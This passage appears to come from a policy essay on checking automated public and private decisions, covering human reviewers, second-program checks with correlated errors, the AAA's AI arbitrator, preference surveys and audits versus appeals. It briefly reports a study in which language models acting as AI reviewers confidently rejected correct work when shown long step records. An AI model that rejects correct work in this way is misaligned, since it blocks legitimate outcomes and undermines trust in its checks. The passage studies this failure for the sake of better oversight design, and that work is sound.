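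She should also form a view before she sees the program's answer. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that have reduced over-reliance. In the caseworker experiment, on questions where the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it were right 18.5% of the time, and people who saw no suggestion were right 38% of the time. But the second group was still wrong 62% of the time, so an agency would be foolish to let a blind second opinion replace the program's answer automatically. It should compare the two and, where they differ, have somebody go back to the evidence.

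The reviewer also needs real authority. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers of high-risk systems must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and must be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns these duties into questions for employers, such as whether an overseer can correct a misread CV or change a ranking outside a few predefined exceptions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding must not harm the reviewer's career when her employer measures how many cases she completes. It also recommends training reviewers with cases the program is known to get wrong. An agency could measure d, rather than guess it, by slipping such cases into the ordinary queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

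A plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada shows how incentives can undermine formal authority. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that would draft rulings from hearing transcripts and documents, and was meant to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee could sign the draft or revise it, but the agency would investigate the discrepancy if he revised it. The investigation might reveal a fault in the program, but it also makes revising a draft more trouble for the referee than signing it. The agency could reduce that pressure by also investigating a random sample of the rulings he signed unchanged.

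Five minutes may be too short anyway, because a referee can read a draft in that time but can hardly check it against the transcript of a long hearing. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Green has the same concern about people who review banned Gmail accounts on a tight schedule. A reviewer's independence adds little if he has time only to agree.

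### Review by another program

A second program can read every case in full, without tiring, for less than it would cost any agency to have staff do it. If the program is deterministic, it also gives the same result whenever it is given the same input. Whether it finds the first program's errors depends on how far the two programs make the same mistakes.

Suppose a program makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. A second program, with the same 2% error rate, decides the same cases. If the two programs' mistakes are unrelated, their answers will differ on 1,960 of the cases the first got wrong and 1,960 of those it got right. A person then has to examine 3,920 cases instead of 100,000, and only the 40 errors that both programs made go undetected.

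Now suppose the second program learned from similar data and repeats 70% of the first one's mistakes. It will disagree with only 600 of the wrong decisions, and the other 1,400 will pass because both programs agree on them. The programs will agree in 98.8% of cases, compared with 96.1% when their mistakes were unrelated. An agency that treats agreement as a sign of quality will therefore prefer the check that catches fewer errors.

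Buying the second program from another company may reduce the overlap, but it cannot help if both programs receive the same false record or apply the same mistaken rule. A second program would have approved Robodebt's averages if the department had programmed it to average too. The second program is more useful if it reads the payslip directly, without being given the figure that the first one extracted.

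AI reviewers can also err by rejecting too much. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by language models that checked other AI systems' work on compliance tasks. When the models saw a long, elaborate record of the steps taken, they did not miss more errors, but some of them confidently rejected correct work. Labeling the record removed part of this effect. In the terms of the earlier model, f went up and d did not go down, so an agency has to measure the two separately before it relies on an AI reviewer.

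Some arbitration now combines AI analysis with a human decision. The American Arbitration Association runs private proceedings in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. In November 2025 it began to offer an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses, as it announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The parties submit their documents and check the program's summaries. The program then analyses the issues, which the parties can also correct, and a human arbitrator considers all this and issues the award. According to the Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the procedure saves 35–45% in cost and 20–25% in time.

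The parties' check is the best part of this design. Each side knows the facts and has a strong interest in finding any omission that favours the other. A benefits agency could do the same by sending a claimant the program's summary of her case before anybody decides it. The final human check is weaker than it sounds, because the arbitrator sees the program's analysis before settling on a view. According to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*, the program learned from arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases. It may therefore reproduce their good and bad habits.

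Parties to an arbitration can choose the procedure, unlike benefits claimants, but courts may still object to too much automation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how to detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious blunder, such as an invented case. If the arbitrator had recorded a provisional view before the AI analysis, a court could see whether the analysis had changed it.

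### Whether people accept the reviewer

People may want a human reviewer even if a program would make fewer mistakes. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers each to make eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and which safeguards they offered.

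| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| A human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

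The availability of an appeal mattered no more to applicants when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified people than when it rejected 10%. It should have mattered more if they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, and Wang and colleagues think people may value the procedure partly for its own sake. That is some evidence against Adams-Prassl's verdict as far as dignity is concerned, although people who want a human reviewer may not be treated well by one. The respondents also knew that a re-review was available but not how well it worked, so some may have expected little from an appeal to an employer that made so many mistakes.

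Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found a similar preference in a study of how a city might detect illegal holiday rentals. After interviewing 21 people who let their homes, they showed 223 participants either a fully automated process or one that combined a person with an AI system. Participants rated the combination as more capable and benevolent, and those who thought the decision-maker was capable and honest also tended to find the process fair. Earlier comparisons of the two had been inconclusive.

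These experiments did not offer anyone a second AI as the reviewer, but an older study compared human and algorithmic reviewers. In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso proposed that people prefer a human because they expect to influence one more easily, and found the preference stronger among people who like to control their lives. It is reasonable to want that influence in order to explain a late payslip, but it is a worse basis for designing a review if it means that articulate people win more often.

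The preference for humans also has limits. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm in a range of scenarios, especially if it had a practical advantage such as speed or cost. Wang and colleagues cite research in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. An agency could therefore offer an immediate automated recheck, followed by review by a person for anyone still dissatisfied. But the recheck should not use up the time allowed for an appeal or become another required stage before it.

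### One finding and 100,000 cases

Job seekers valued an audit less than any other safeguard. This makes sense for a person who has just been rejected, since an audit will not get her an interview, and the audits in that experiment looked for bias between groups. But the number of decisions a large system makes is a reason to prefer checks that cover more than one case.

Suppose again that 2,000 of 100,000 decisions are wrong, and that 5% of the people wrongly treated appeal successfully. Appeals then repair 100 errors and leave 1,900. What happens next depends on what caused them:

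| Cause of the 2,000 errors | Repaired by appeals | Repaired once the agency applies the finding to every case | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fault | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| A shared fault in 1,200, separate causes in 800 | 100 | 1,240 | 760 |
| Separate causes in all 2,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,900 |

In the middle row, appeals have already corrected 60 of the shared errors and 40 of the others. Applying the finding corrects the remaining 1,140 shared errors but leaves the other 760 errors uncorrected.

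Someone has to notice a shared fault before it can be corrected across many cases. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors. But a tribunal that records only "appeal allowed" a hundred times will not see that the same formula caused the error in every case. Reviewers should record the cause of each error in a form others can count.

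Random audits find some faults that appeals miss, including mistakes in people's favour. An auditor who decides 400 randomly chosen cases afresh can expect to find about eight of the 2,000 errors, enough to suggest a common cause if there is one. In the American food benefit programme, quality control reviewers already check samples of cases from state agencies, and Gosciak and colleagues used the resulting data on errors to choose topics for their questions.

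A small audit will often miss a rare fault. If a fault harms only 50 people in 100,000, a sample of 400 has an 18% chance of including any of them. If each of the 50 has a 5% chance of appealing successfully, there is a 92% chance that at least one will succeed. Huq calls individuals too erratic a safeguard and prefers frequent audits. Audits are the better choice for a fault that affects thousands, but Kaminski and Urban's individual right to contest decisions is more likely to reveal a serious fault that affects only a few.

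A test case can settle a shared legal question while similar appeals wait. The law on closed cases determines how much the ruling helps people who did not appeal. Under Britain's "anti-test-case rule", in section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, these claimants generally benefit from a ruling only from its date, even if the department had misread the law for years. This protects public budgets, but it also lets the department keep most of the money it saved by misreading the law. The United States has sometimes reopened old refusals. After the Supreme Court held in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990) that the test for children's disability benefits was too strict, the government had to reconsider the claims of hundreds of thousands of children it had refused since 1980.

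A test case still needs someone willing to bring it. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. With such a right, an organisation of claimants could use records from many cases to challenge the formula itself, and no member would have to recognise the fault in her own letter.

Once a reviewer has established a shared fault, the agency should find everyone the fault could have affected and decide their cases again, without waiting for them to apply. If the formula was wrong and the agency kept its records, it can recalculate the payments overnight. If the formula needed information that the agency never collected, such as fortnightly wages, the agency has to ask for that information and should at least suspend any debts until it has the answers. A lender whose program misread missing card limits could rescore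 everyone it refused while the fault lasted and invite those above the cut-off to apply again.

The new decisions can also be wrong, so people need notice of them and a fresh chance to appeal. The earlier caution about reclaiming money that people received in good faith applies to mass corrections too. The agency should also publish how many people the fault affected, how many cases it has decided again and when it expects to finish. Australia's tribunal can already make a department respond to a systemic problem. If the department also had to report these figures, they would show whether its response had reached the people affected.

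There is no such shortcut for separate errors. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier model, who corrects 80% of wrong decisions and wrongly changes 5% of right ones, reviewed all 100,000 cases. She would correct 1,600 errors and create 4,900 new ones. The agency would do far better to send her only the 3,920 cases on which two programs with unrelated mistakes disagree, where she would correct 1,568 errors and create 98. If the second program repeated 70% of the first one's mistakes, she would correct only 480.
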